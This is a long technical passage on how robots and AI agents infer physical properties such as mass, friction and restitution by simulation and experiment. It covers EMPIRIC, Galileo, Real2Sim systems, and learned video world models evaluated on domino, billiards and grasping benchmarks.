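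Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten candidates for each of four unknowns, the agent needs 10,000 simulations, so most systems test a sample of combinations or search for a good one. *D-REX* (2026) uses gradients from a differentiable engine to find the mass of an object that a robot has pushed. It adjusts the mass m to minimize

L(m) = Σ |simulated state − real state|²

where the sum runs over all time steps. This gives a single best mass but not the range of other masses that would fit nearly as well. D-REX also uses a pushing task designed to reduce the effects of friction, because friction can make the mass impossible to determine.

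### What a push can and cannot reveal

A block of mass m that slides under a steady push F accelerates at

a = F/m − μg

Measuring one acceleration of a pushed block gives one equation with two unknowns, the block's mass and its coefficient of friction μ. If a 4-newton push accelerates the block at 1 metre per second squared, the block could weigh 1.35 kilograms with μ = 0.2, or 0.81 kilograms with μ = 0.4. *Learning to Identify Physical Parameters from Video Using Differentiable Physics* (2020) reports that, because of this problem, its method could infer a simulated block's mass or friction but not both. Pushing the block into another one of the same material and known mass solved this, because the two then moved on together and their motion supplied the missing equation.

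A push of a different strength can also separate the two. With 6 newtons, the heavier block would accelerate at 2.5 m/s² and the lighter one at 3.5 m/s². But this works only if the block accelerates. In a slow push at steady speed, F always equals μmg, so repeating the push doesn't separate mass from friction. *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020) found that slow pushes give a good estimate of mass times friction, but the separate values can be far from the truth. The product is enough to predict another slow push, but not a collision, where the mass matters separately.

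*Nudge Before You Push* (2026) measured this ambiguity in simulated objects that a robot touches before moving them. When friction was unknown, the best possible estimate of mass from the object's resistance was off by 0.639 kilograms on average, and a trained neural network's estimate was off by 0.652. In another test, adding a second nudge at right angles to the first cut the average mass error from 0.719 to 0.644 kilograms. It also helped locate the centre of mass, but a second nudge on the same face did not.

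If the block doesn't move at all, the robot learns only that friction was strong enough to hold it:

F ≤ μmg, so m ≥ F/(μg)

If a 4-newton push doesn't move the block and μ = 0.4, the block weighs at least 1.02 kilograms, but it could weigh ten or a thousand. If the robot knows only that μ is no higher than 0.9, the lower limit drops to 0.45 kilograms. To get an upper limit, the robot has to push hard enough to move the block.

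The properties an agent can learn depend on the experiment. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) used eight simulated throws to estimate an object's centre of mass and total mass. The error was 1 per cent of the initial uncertainty for the centre of mass, but still 74 per cent for the total mass, because an object in free flight moves in the same way whatever its mass. Mass also cancels out in a row of identical dominoes, so a robot cannot learn their mass by watching them fall. The same work estimated restitution from a dropped ball, to within 0.04 on bouncy floors and 0.06 to 0.09 on the least bouncy ones, where the simulator's soft contacts differed most from the formula used for the estimates.

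### Galileo: learning from videos

In *Galileo* (2015), Wu, Yildirim and colleagues inferred physical parameters from real videos. They filmed about 100 objects made of 15 materials, including dough and porcelain, on a ramp tilted at 10 or 20 degrees. Some objects slid down and hit a cardboard box or a piece of foam. A tracking program measured shapes, positions and velocities, so the four unknowns in each video were the masses and friction coefficients of the two objects.

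Galileo searched for these values with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the possibilities in random steps. At each step, it changed one value, ran the Bullet physics engine and compared the simulated velocities with the tracked ones. It kept changes that improved the match and occasionally one that worsened it, which helps the search escape a poor region. For each of 150 videos, the researchers ran 16 searches of 75 rounds and took the best match.

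They then used the estimates to train a neural network that predicts mass and friction from a still picture. For objects it had not been trained on, its predicted masses had a correlation of 0.44 with the true masses, compared with 0.71 for the same network trained on measured masses. Starting the search from the network's predictions made the search faster and more accurate.

Galileo did about as well as people at judging which of two colliding objects was heavier and how far an object would move after a collision. But both did no better than chance at predicting whether an object they had seen slide down the 20-degree ramp would also slide down the 10-degree one. An object starts to slide if its friction coefficient is below the tangent of the slope's angle, which is 0.36 at 20 degrees and 0.18 at 10. Seeing it slide on the steep ramp shows only that its coefficient is below 0.36, so it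 may or may not slide on the shallow one, unless its speed gives a good estimate of friction.

Yildirim told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that these shared errors were further evidence that people understand scenes by simulating them. The evidence seems weak, because both people and Galileo tended to predict that the object would move, and a shared bias can have other causes.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

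Unlike the Galileo model, which couldn't touch anything, the agents in *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Denil, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) were trained to experiment. They were neural networks that learned by trial and error and had no built-in physics. In one task, an agent could apply a vertical force to any of four blocks before naming the heaviest. The masses changed at random every round and were unrelated to the blocks' appearance, so the agent had to learn a method that would find the heaviest block in any round.

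When one block was usually much heavier than the others, the agents answered as soon as they found a heavy one, which takes two pokes on average. When the masses were often similar, they usually poked at least four times, which is enough to try every block. They also took longer in rounds where the two heaviest blocks were nearly equal. The researchers then replaced the agents' pokes with random ones but still let them decide when to answer. The answers became less accurate, so the agents had learned which pokes were useful as well as how to interpret them.

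In another task, agents had to count the separate pieces in a tower of five blocks, some of them invisibly joined together. They learned to knock the tower over and wait until the pieces were far enough apart to count. When the researchers made each action ten times shorter, a trained agent took roughly ten times as many actions, so it was waiting for the pieces to separate rather than for a fixed number of steps.

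These agents are limited because they output only an answer to the question they were trained on. An agent that correctly identifies the third block as the heaviest still does not give a mass estimate that a physics engine could use for a different task.

### EMPIRIC: adding missing physics to an engine

Better estimates of mass and friction don't help if the engine leaves out an important process. For example, an ordinary rigid-body engine won't predict that two blocks stick together once the glue between them has set, whatever masses and friction it is given. The agent in *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds such processes to an engine by writing code that simulates them. ExoPredicator, which Liang had also worked on, instead learns rules about when a process will have its effect.

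EMPIRIC's agent is a language model that can write and run programs. It begins with a physics engine and a model of the scene, and extends the engine with Python code. This code can apply forces, join bodies or track quantities the engine doesn't include, such as water temperature. Liang and colleagues call the combination a residual world model, because the new code has to cover only what the engine leaves out.

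At each time step, the engine moves the bodies, then the added code updates its own quantities and applies their effects. The parameters θ now include the engine's masses and friction coefficients as well as new values such as the glue's setting time. The glue program tracks how long two blocks have been touching and joins them when that time passes the setting time. The model can therefore make different predictions for two pairs of blocks that look the same but have been touching for different lengths of time.

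The agent tests its code by replaying its recorded actions in the simulator. If some values of θ reproduce what happened, it keeps the program and narrows down the values. If none do, it looks for a missing process and rewrites the code.

### Estimating a range of values

EMPIRIC uses a version of Bayes' rule in which a measure of error takes the place of the likelihood:

P(θ | recordings) is proportional to P(θ) × exp(−E(θ)/(2λ))

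E(θ) adds up the squared differences between the simulated and recorded motion, relative to the error expected in each measurement. Very large differences count for less than their square, so one domino falling the wrong way doesn't dominate the estimate. Objects' resting positions get 25 times as much weight as their positions at other moments, because simulations reproduce resting positions more reliably than the tumbling that precedes them.

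The number λ (lambda) is at least 1, and it rises when even the best simulation fits the recordings poorly. A higher λ widens the range of plausible parameter values. Without λ, the agent could be very confident about the parameters of a bad model.

In the simulated tests, EMPIRIC treated the parameters as independent, measuring the uncertainty of each one while holding the others at their best values. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the uncertainty range too narrow when parameters are related, as mass and friction often are. If a slow push determines the product of mass and friction to within 5 per cent, holding friction fixed makes the mass appear certain to within 5 per cent too, even though a block half as heavy with twice the friction would fit equally well. On the real robot, the agent instead sampled complete sets of parameters, which preserves the relationships between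 them.

### Choosing a plan

The agent draws K sets of parameters and starting states from its estimates and simulates each candidate plan in all of them. In the simulated tests, K was 16. For a plan ω (omega), the estimated probability of success is

success(ω) = (1/K) × Σ R(rollout of ω from xᵢ with θᵢ)

Here xᵢ and θᵢ are the starting state and parameters in draw i. R is 1 if the rollout reaches the goal without breaking the task's rules, and 0 otherwise. The agent prefers the plan with the highest score.

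Suppose a robot wants one domino to topple a heavier one with a single blow. With a restitution of 0.5, the second domino can be up to 1.65 times as heavy as the first. If the robot estimates the ratio at 1.5, a single simulation predicts success. But if that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, the second domino has a 23 per cent chance of being too heavy, so about four of the 16 rollouts would fail. The robot could then try another arrangement or get a better estimate of the weight before acting.

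The agent tests every plan on the same 16 draws, so no plan wins just because it got easier ones. With only 16 draws, each score still has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. The scores also end up too high if the agent keeps changing a plan until it works on those particular draws. EMPIRIC's tool for refining plans therefore also scores the final plan on fresh draws.

### Choosing an experiment

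The agent can also use its rollouts to find an experiment that would teach it something. It writes yes-or-no tests, such as whether a domino has fallen, and calculates how much the answer would reveal about θ:

information gain = H(average of rᵢ) − average of H(rᵢ)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

rᵢ is the probability of a "yes" in draw i, allowing for sensor noise. H is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is. It is 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The formula takes the answer's current unpredictability and subtracts what would remain if the agent knew θ.

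If eight draws predict with certainty that the domino will fall and the other eight that it will stand, the experiment yields 1 bit of information on average. A split of 12 to four yields 0.81 bits, and full agreement yields none. The experiment also yields none if the camera is so unreliable that every draw gives both answers equal probability, even though the result is then as hard to predict as when the draws split evenly.

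The agent ranks experiments by their average information gain over the relevant tests. EMPIRIC has no formula for weighing that information against time in the real environment, so the agent judges for itself whether the information is worth the time. While carrying out a plan, the agent checks the expected result of each action and by default stops when that result probably hasn't happened.

### Results in simulation

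Liang and colleagues tested EMPIRIC in five simulated worlds. The tasks were to arrange dominoes, glue blocks into a bridge, lift a box with balloons, fill and boil jugs of water, and move a ball with fans. Each agent had five runs per world, and a run counted as solved only if the agent completed every training and test task. All the agents used the language model Claude Opus 5.

| Agent | Runs solved, out of 25 |
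|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| Agent with the true physics supplied | 25 |
| Agent with no simulator supplied | 16 |
| Agent with the scene and engine code supplied | 14 |
| Agent that writes its own model without a base simulator | 16 |
| EMPIRIC without parameter fitting | 20 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |

The agent with the scene and engine code solved no more runs than the agent without them. It could have simulated its plans, but it wasn't required to. The baselines sometimes built their own models. In one run, the agent with no simulator fitted the strength of the wind and used its own model to simulate when to brake the ball.

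In the domino task, the first domino and the target stood in line during training but at right angles in the test, so the row had to turn a corner. Several baseline agents went wrong by extending what had worked in a straight row, without modelling how a blow at an angle can twist the next domino instead of toppling it forwards. In a recorded EMPIRIC run, the agent added no new code but raised the friction coefficient from the engine's default of 0.10 to 0.50 to match the training row. It then found in simulation that two movable dominoes could turn the row through 90 degrees, and this arrangement worked in every rollout before the agent built the row.

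EMPIRIC's lead over the three baselines is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.002 by Fisher's exact test). The evidence that parameter fitting and explicit uncertainty each contribute is weaker, with p-values of about 0.05 and 0.11 on the same test. Neither comparison isolates a single ability, because the version without a fitting tool could still estimate values with its own code, and the version without explicit uncertainty also lost information about sensor noise.

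Fitting and explicit uncertainty appeared to matter most in the balloon world, where the agent can't undo a release and a balloon that touches the ceiling bursts. EMPIRIC solved all five runs there, but only two without fitting and three without explicit uncertainty. In one failure, the agent released a balloon because its simulation predicted 15 millimetres of clearance, although earlier overshoots had been larger. With water and fans, both reduced versions solved every run, sometimes in fewer steps than EMPIRIC. Cautious actions, such as stopping well before a jug was full, worked over a wide range of parameter values.

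### A fan and two dominoes

Liang and colleagues also tried EMPIRIC on a real robot arm with a fan and two 15-centimetre-tall dominoes. The green domino was solid wood and the grey one was hollow plastic, but the agent didn't know their masses or how the wind would act on them. It first had to land the lighter domino in a target area with one gust.

The agent placed the green domino about 25 centimetres from the fan and ran the fan for two seconds, because its rollouts differed most on the outcome of this test. The domino stayed upright. In the same test, the grey domino toppled and came to rest about 12 centimetres downwind, inside the target. The agent then wrote a program that modelled the wind as a constant force while the fan was on and a fading force after it stopped.

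The table compares its estimates before and after the two gusts. The earlier values follow from the flat ranges with which it started.

| Quantity | Before the gusts | After the gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of green domino | 0.22 ± 0.11 kg | 0.30 ± 0.06 kg |
| Mass of grey domino | 0.22 ± 0.11 kg | 0.16 ± 0.07 kg |
| Friction coefficient | 0.53 ± 0.22 | 0.62 ± 0.15 |
| Wind force | 0.78 ± 0.42 N | 0.40 ± 0.14 N |
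| Time for the wind to fade | 3.1 ± 1.7 s | 3.3 ± 1.5 s |

The estimate of the green domino's mass is less informative than it looks, because the agent could infer only a lower limit from a domino that didn't move. The upper limit of 0.40 kilograms came from the prior. A flat distribution from 0.19 to 0.40 kilograms would have almost the same average and spread as the estimate in the table. The agent also learned very little about how quickly the wind faded.

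This was still enough to make a plan. For the test, the researchers moved the centre of the target from 34 to 51 centimetres from the fan, and the heavier, green domino had to land there. The agent's model predicted that the wind could not carry the green domino into the target from any starting position, so the agent stood the grey domino between the fan and the green one, where the wind would knock the grey domino into the green one. The agent had never tried a collision between the two, but the engine already included collisions.

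The agent predicted that the green domino would slide 10.1 ± 2.3 centimetres. It slid 9.9 centimetres and landed in the target. The close match is partly luck, because if the stated uncertainty was right, a result this close to the prediction would happen only about once in 14 tries. The prediction also depends on the assumption that the green domino's mass is at most 0.40 kilograms. A higher limit would have allowed for a heavier domino, which the same blow might not have moved far enough.

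Liang and colleagues recorded only this one run on the real robot. EMPIRIC must be given the scene geometry and skills such as picking up a domino, and it doesn't learn which features to extract from images. In the simulated tests, it needed fewer steps in the environment but more computation. The median run took 107 minutes and 424 simulations, while the agent with no simulator supplied took 64 minutes. The researchers haven't tested whether the probabilities EMPIRIC assigns are accurate, and these don't account for the possibility that the program itself is wrong.

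### Building the scene from observation

EMPIRIC has to be given the scene. Other systems reconstruct it, and they differ in how they obtain the hidden properties. In *Scalable Real2Sim* (Pfaff, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a robot lifts each object, turns it in front of a camera to reconstruct its shape, then swings it along a path designed to reveal its mass and how that mass is distributed. Sensors measure the torque in the arm's joints, and the system subtracts the torque due to the arm itself to find the torque due to the object.

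A robot that lifts an object avoids confusing its mass with friction because the object doesn't slide. The average mass error was 1.3 per cent on test objects with known properties. For a 3D-printed bottle, the error was 1.2 per cent for mass and 6.3 per cent for the centre of mass, but 359 per cent for rotational inertia. A robot could calculate the inertia of a solid domino from its shape and mass, but not that of a hollow one with an unknown interior. Pfaff and colleagues left friction and other contact properties for future work, so a robot would still have to push the object to learn those.

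*SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs objects from only one colour image with depth information. A vision-language model guesses their mass, friction and centre of mass from general knowledge. The same model proposes actions, examines the simulated results and revises the actions until one works. In one task, a robot had to push a bottle a set distance without toppling it. The first proposals pushed it too far, pushed it too little or knocked it over, but a revised push worked in simulation and on the real robot.

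This is much quicker than experimenting, but a full carton and an empty one can look the same. If the guessed mass is wrong, the simulation may predict that a push is safe when it would topple the carton. EMPIRIC's rollouts would differ in such a case, so the agent would know to test the weight first.

*Agentic Real2Sim* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) turns recordings of robots handling objects into MuJoCo simulations. The system estimates an object's mass and contact properties from what the object is and what it seems to be made of. It reproduced 242 of 500 recordings, counting a simulation as a success if at least one of three AI judges scored it 8 out of 10 or higher. The researchers didn't check the physical parameters directly, because each recording contains too little interaction with any one object.

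They also ran one robot controller on six pick-and-place tasks in both simulation and reality, and its success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.92. This supports using the simulations to predict which tasks will be harder, but it is weaker evidence that the masses are right, because a gripper may lift a 100-gram object as easily as a 200-gram one. The same error can matter more in other tasks. For example, doubling the mass of one domino can stop a row from falling.

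## Can a model learned from video take the place of an explicit simulator?

A model learned from video can't yet replace an explicit simulator when the outcome depends on a narrow margin or on a property the camera doesn't show, such as mass. But it can already help a robot plan ordinary tasks. It also starts from a camera image, so nobody has to build the scene, and it can cover materials that lack good equations.

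Learned models differ in what they predict. An object network predicts the motion of each object, a representation predictor predicts an abstract summary of the next scene, and an interactive world model generates the next frames of video. The type of prediction determines whether a user can find a domino's mass in the model and change it.

### Object networks

An object network works through a list of objects, as a physics engine does, but learns from recorded motion how the objects affect each other. Its input for each domino is the position, angle and recent velocity, along with any fixed properties that the designers chose to include. For each pair of nearby objects, the network computes a message, a short list of numbers that does the job of the forces between them. It then adds up the messages for each object and converts the total into an acceleration:

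message from j to i = R(xᵢ, xⱼ, θᵢ, θⱼ)

acceleration of i = O(xᵢ, θᵢ, sum of messages to i)

Here x is an object's state, θ is its fixed properties, and R and O are neural networks. The program uses the accelerations to update the velocities and positions, as a physics engine would, then repeats the process. Training adjusts R and O to bring the predicted accelerations closer to the recorded ones. The program uses the same R for every pair of objects and the same O for every object, so networks trained on five dominoes can run on a row of twenty.

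If θ includes mass and friction, a user can read and change them as easily as in an engine, and an agent can estimate them by parameter inference. But the predictions after a change are reliable only if the new value is within the range of the training data. If every training domino weighed the same, the network couldn't learn what mass does, and raising the mass could change its predictions in any way. If the designers left mass out of θ, a user can't change it, because training has built the usual mass into R and O.

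*Learning Visual Predictive Models of Physics for Playing Billiards* (Fragkiadaki, Agrawal and colleagues, 2015) describes an early relative of these networks that played billiards on a simulated table. The model took pictures centred on one ball at a time and applied the same network to every ball. In 2016, DeepMind's interaction networks instead took lists of object states and relations as input. By 2020, DeepMind's graph network simulators were modelling water and sand as thousands of particles that exchange messages. DeepMind researchers reported in 2022 that graph networks trained on a handful of real cube tosses predicted such tosses more accurately than hand-engineered robotics simulators. Since then, much of the work has gone into large models that learn directly from video.

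The billiards network received the current picture, the three before it and the force on the ball, and predicted the ball's velocity in each of the next 20 frames. To look further ahead, the program moved the balls in the picture by the predicted amounts and ran the network again. Collisions were the hardest to predict, even with a single ball that could hit only the walls. Near a collision, the predicted direction was off by 9.8 degrees one frame ahead and by 54.8 degrees 20 frames ahead. Assuming that the ball never changes velocity gave errors of 23.2 and 123 degrees. Averaged over all frames, though, that assumption was better than the network at predicting one frame ahead, because most frames had no collision.

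Networks trained with two or three balls also worked with up to six, and on tables much larger than those in training. This suggests that they had learned something general about bouncing. But every ball had the same size and density, so they could not have learned how mass affects a collision. If someone had replaced one ball with a lead ball that looked the same, the networks would have predicted the same collision.

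### Representation predictors

A representation predictor first converts an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then predicts the next list from the current one and the action:

z = E(image)

predicted next z = P(z, a)

The encoder E and the predictor P are both neural networks. Training compares the predicted representation with the one that E produces from the real next image. An encoder that produced the same numbers for every image would make prediction perfectly accurate but useless, so designers have to prevent this. Some systems do so by also training the model to reconstruct the image from the representation. The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) in DreamerV3, a learning agent, also carries a memory from step to step. Part of the model's state is determined by what came before, and part is sampled at random, which lets the model represent uncertainty.

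To plan, the agent encodes a photograph of the goal, uses the model to predict the outcome of many series of actions, and picks the series whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's. The model doesn't need to predict every fibre of the carpet under the dominoes. But it may also leave out a gap of a tenth of a millimetre between the last domino and the glass, if such gaps rarely helped prediction in training.

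A model learned from video represents mass and friction only if they helped prediction during training, and it usually spreads them over many unlabelled numbers. A single photograph of a painted domino can't show whether it is hollow, but several frames of a finger pushing it might. Researchers can train a small extra network, called a probe, to read the mass from the representation. Setting the mass is harder, because changing those numbers may change other features of the scene.

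### Interactive world models

An interactive world model generates video in response to actions. Its input is the recent frames and the latest action, which may be a key press, a camera movement or a robot command. Many such models begin with random noise and remove it in stages until a new frame remains. They then add that frame to the recent ones and repeat. Written as a formula,

next frame ~ p(next frame | earlier frames, actions so far)

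The sign ~ means that the model draws the frame at random from a distribution, so the same push can end differently in different runs. Any mistake in one frame becomes part of the input for predicting the next.

Ordinary video doesn't come with action labels. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, point out that it also lacks force signals, and that robot recordings, which do include commands, are expensive to collect. A common way to fill in the missing actions is to infer a latent action, a code for what changed between consecutive frames. Google DeepMind's first Genie model (2024) used this method to learn its controls from unlabelled video. A latent action can represent "the finger moves right", but the method doesn't tie it to a force in newtons.

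An interactive world model has no explicit variable for mass or friction. It predicts motion from the patterns it learned between appearance and motion in its training videos, and from what recent frames show of the current scene. A prompt such as "a lead domino" may change the result, but it can't set the second domino's mass to 1.7 times that of the first.

| Model | Where mass and friction are | Can a user read them? | Can a user set them? |
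|---|---|---|---|
| Object network with these inputs | In the inputs | Yes | Yes, within the range of the training data |
| Object network without them | Built into the weights | No | No |
| Representation predictor | Spread through the representation, if present | Sometimes, with a probe | Not dependably |
| Interactive world model | Implied by recent frames and weights | Mostly by watching what happens | Only roughly, through the prompt or first image |

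### Simple physics without the video

Some of a video model's errors come from interpreting images and some from predicting motion. In the *SmallWorlds* tests, Li and colleagues gave networks no images, only the exact positions, orientations and velocities of simulated objects and the forces applied to them. Each of the ten physical tasks has one kind of motion, such as free fall, a swinging pendulum or an elastic collision.

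They trained four kinds of network on the same randomly collected data: an RSSM; a transformer, the design behind most language models; Diffusion Forcing, which removes noise from a predicted sequence; and MoSim, which predicts rates of change and adds them up over time, much as a physics engine does. Each network received ten true steps and then predicted the next 90 without correction. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the tasks. Units differ between tasks, so compare numbers only within a column.

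| Network | Spin | Rolling | Circular motion | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 341.6 | 0.026 | 0.823 | 0.084 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.014 | 0.978 | 0.023 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.32 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0012 |
| MoSim | 0.632 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 |

MoSim performed best on three of the four tasks. In the rotation task, its typical error was about 800 times smaller than the RSSM's. MoSim's design fits smooth motion, and its users also specify which numbers are positions and which are velocities. On two Atari games, where states change abruptly, it performed worst of the four models. Much of its accuracy therefore comes from structure that people built in.

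The RSSM came last in three tasks, but this is only weak evidence against representation predictors. Their main benefit is discarding irrelevant detail, and these states contained none. The four tasks in the table also don't test one object hitting another, which matters most for dominoes.

### A ball, a platform and twenty dominoes

*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares interactive world models with Unity, a widely used game engine. Both start from the same image and receive matching actions. Unity supplies the true positions, speeds and contacts for its run, but the researchers have to estimate them for the world model from its video.

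In the BeamDomino scene, the user pushes a heavy ball across the floor towards a platform on legs. In the standard version, the ball knocks out a leg, the platform tips, a second ball rolls off the top, and a row of 20 dominoes falls. With a small change in its starting state, the first ball may instead clip a leg without bringing the platform down and then hit the dominoes itself, or it may miss the platform and hit the dominoes first.

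Of the six systems in the study, only Google's Project Genie qualified for this test. The others had no suitable way to apply a force to the ball, because their controls move a camera or a character. A person steered Genie by hand.

The vision-language model GPT-5.4 judged the videos. For each stage, it looked at eight frames and answered two multiple-choice questions, one about what happens and one about why. The correct answers came from Unity's record of the run and the rendered frames, and people reviewed them. A run counted as preserving the full causal chain only if the judge answered every question correctly.

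| Path of the ball | Unity runs with the full chain | Project Genie runs with the full chain |
|---|---|---|
| Knocks out a leg, and the platform falls | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Clips a leg, then hits the dominoes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Misses the platform and hits the dominoes first | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

Unity defines the right answer, so the two chains marked wrong for it were errors in judging. Eight frames don't always show a ball clipping a leg. With four frames per question, Unity's score fell to 53 per cent. The judge agreed with the answer key 88.4 per cent of the time, and human reviewers did only slightly better, at 89.5 per cent.

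Genie's result of 3 out of 15, or 20 per cent, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 48 per cent. The difference from Unity is too large to be a judging error (p = 0.0007), although the p-value somewhat overstates the certainty because the five runs of each version share one Unity reference, so Unity's 15 results aren't independent.

Two features of the test helped Genie. The judge saw Genie's whole clip for every question, because manual control shifts the timing, but only the matching segment of Unity's clip. Hu and colleagues also excluded runs from the total if the opening scene differed so much that the expected stages were missing. However, a person steering by hand can't exactly reproduce a tiny change in the ball's path. If the versions differ partly in the ball's starting speed, a still opening image also doesn't show that difference. Genie may have failed some runs because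 it received the wrong push or too little information, rather than because it got the physics wrong.

When the judge answered each causal question separately, it was right 90 per cent of the time for Genie and 100 per cent for Unity. Hu and colleagues conclude that Genie can generate plausible single events but can't combine them into a chain. The clipped-leg results complicate that conclusion. Genie matched Unity's average on the separate questions but produced no complete chain, because a single wrong answer fails the whole run.

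The evidence is stronger when the ball hits the dominoes first. Genie scored 30 points below Unity on the separate causal questions and 47 points below on what happens. All three of Genie's successes came from the standard version, in which the ball brings down the platform. If the version made no difference, all three would come from the same version about one time in 15, so this may be chance.

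The comparison with Unity shows how well Genie can stand in for an engine, which is the question here, but not what a real ball and platform would do. Engines also simulate real impacts imperfectly, and in BeamDomino a small error changes the outcome.

In a billiards scene, the ball's momentum and energy were off by 26.8 per cent of their peak values in Genie's videos and by 23.3 per cent in Matrix-Game 2.0's. The same measurement on Unity's own video gave an error of 4.9 per cent. In a driving scene, Matrix-Game 2.0 left the car parked and moved the camera past it, so the scenery changed much as it would have from a moving car.

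Ordinary measures of image similarity can miss such faults. On BeamDomino, Genie's frames around the collisions scored 0.60 for similarity to Unity's, and those of another generator, LingBot-World, scored 0.61, but these scores don't measure whether the dominoes fell for the right reason.

### Missed grasps that become successes

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared video generated by world models with real events. They recorded 335 episodes in which human hands and two kinds of robot picked fruit, hung towels, poured water and opened drawers. Each model received the first image and the recorded movements of an episode, and generated the rest. In one example, the real gripper closed without catching the fruit, but the gripper in the generated video lifted it.

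An agent can't rely on a world model with this error to check a plan. If the model shows a bad grasp succeeding, the agent has no reason to look for a better one. In the domino case, the model would show every push bringing down the row.

The researchers deliberately included failures, and about 40 per cent of the attempts failed in the episodes that people performed or controlled. These episodes lasted about two minutes each. A vision-language model scored the outcome of each generated attempt by comparing its last frame with a list of facts from the real one, such as whether a green cup was in the gripper. For one robot, the AgiBot G2, the table shows this outcome score and a score for how closely the arm and objects followed their real paths, both from 0 to 100.

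| Model | Path, first 30 seconds | Path, full episode | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 81 | 73 | 73 | 60 |
| Cosmos 3 | 67 | 25 | 53 | 33 |
| Ctrl-World | 57 | 29 | 51 | 38 |
| IRASim | 54 | 38 | 56 | 42 |
| DreamDojo | 54 | 18 | 53 | 38 |

The outcome score covers every kind of wrong result, so it doesn't measure how often the model shows a missed grasp as a success. GE-Sim's score of 60 over full episodes is also weak evidence that it can distinguish a bad grasp from a good one. With 40 per cent of attempts failing, a model that always showed a clean success would match the real result about 60 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough because the score averages several facts for each attempt.

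A robot arm's motion is easier to predict than the motion of the object it handles, because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the object's motion depends on contact and friction. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) gives Cosmos 3 a path score of 89.4 for the arm but only 45.4 for the object. The average of the two matches Cosmos 3's 30-second path score in the table.

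On a second robot, YAM, GE-Sim scored much higher than Cosmos 3 at following the paths over full episodes (60 to 35), but Cosmos 3 scored higher on outcomes (63 to 49). A model that tracks the robot better may therefore be worse for checking a plan.

O'Shei blames training data that is mostly successful demonstrations, from which a model learns that an object moves with a gripper that closes near it. This is plausible, but adding failures hasn't solved the problem. About 20 per cent of the attempts in the training data for the AgiBot G2 were failed or poor. That may be too few to outweigh the much larger amount of video from earlier training.

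Duan and colleagues suggest that GE-Sim does well because it receives the robot's position as a map, aligned with the image, that shows where the gripper will be. They don't treat this as proven. The models also differ in design and earlier training, and GE-Sim had already learned from a robot similar to the AgiBot G2.

### The case for learned models

An explicit simulator needs someone to describe each material, which is manageable for a plastic domino but hard for a wet towel or a lump of dough, whose behaviour depends on many quantities that nobody has measured. Even WMEval's Unity scene replaces fluid simulation with a formula that tilts and wobbles the surface of the liquid in its bottle according to the bottle's acceleration, which rules out pouring and splashing. A learned model can learn from recordings of real towels and water without anyone writing their equations.

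In WorldOracle's tests, the models generally predicted outcomes better for pouring water than for picking fruit, the reverse of what one would expect from a physics engine. The tasks hardest for engines therefore needn't be the hardest for learned models. Duan and colleagues think the large cup made pouring easier, so the result doesn't show that the models are better at liquids than at solids in general.

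A video model also predicts directly from images, so it doesn't need the separate scene description that a physics engine does. Training can correct its errors without anyone diagnosing them, whereas an engine with the wrong contact model may have no parameter settings that fit the data.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, predicts representations of video. It learned first from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data used it to plan how to pick up and place objects, given photographs of the goal. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent for placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings.

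*What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict both future video and the robot's actions. The robot almost never succeeded on tasks outside the training data. When the researchers added a separate network that works out from the predicted images how the robot should move, success rose to 47 per cent. The predicted video therefore contained usable plans that the original system couldn't turn into movements.

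A robot can follow a generated video even if the model that made it can't predict failures. The model only has to generate one good future to propose a plan, and a bias towards success may even help. But to choose between a push that would work and one that would fail, it has to predict the failure correctly. Karcini and colleagues similarly argue that generated experience is useful for training robots only if it preserves the physical consequences of actions. A robot could therefore use a video model to suggest how to move the dominoes and a physics engine to check whether the row would fall.

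### Physical law or familiar appearance?

A correct video of falling dominoes is poor evidence that a model uses physical law, because the training videos probably contain many falling rows. A better test keeps the appearance the same and changes the physics. For example, each clip could begin with a finger giving the second domino the same light nudge. A heavier domino rocks less, so how far it rocks indicates its mass even if paint hides the material. The model would then generate what happens when the first domino falls.

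The researchers would repeat this with second dominoes that weigh from one to ten times as much as the first. A model that relies on how the dominoes look would show the same ending every time. A model that has learned only that slow-moving objects tend to stay upright would show the lighter dominoes falling and the heavier ones standing, but the change would probably come at the wrong weight. If the change came close to the correct weight for several sizes and gaps that weren't in the training data, this would be good evidence that the model calculates something like the effect of mass.

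The reverse test changes the appearance and keeps the physics. If a wooden domino is painted to look like stone, the model should base its prediction on how the domino responds to a nudge, not on how it looks. A similar test could change gravity. If a clip opens with a ball dropping as it would on the Moon, the model should predict that the row of dominoes will fall at about 40 per cent of its speed on Earth. Few training videos show dominoes on the Moon, so a model is unlikely to get this right by remembering one.

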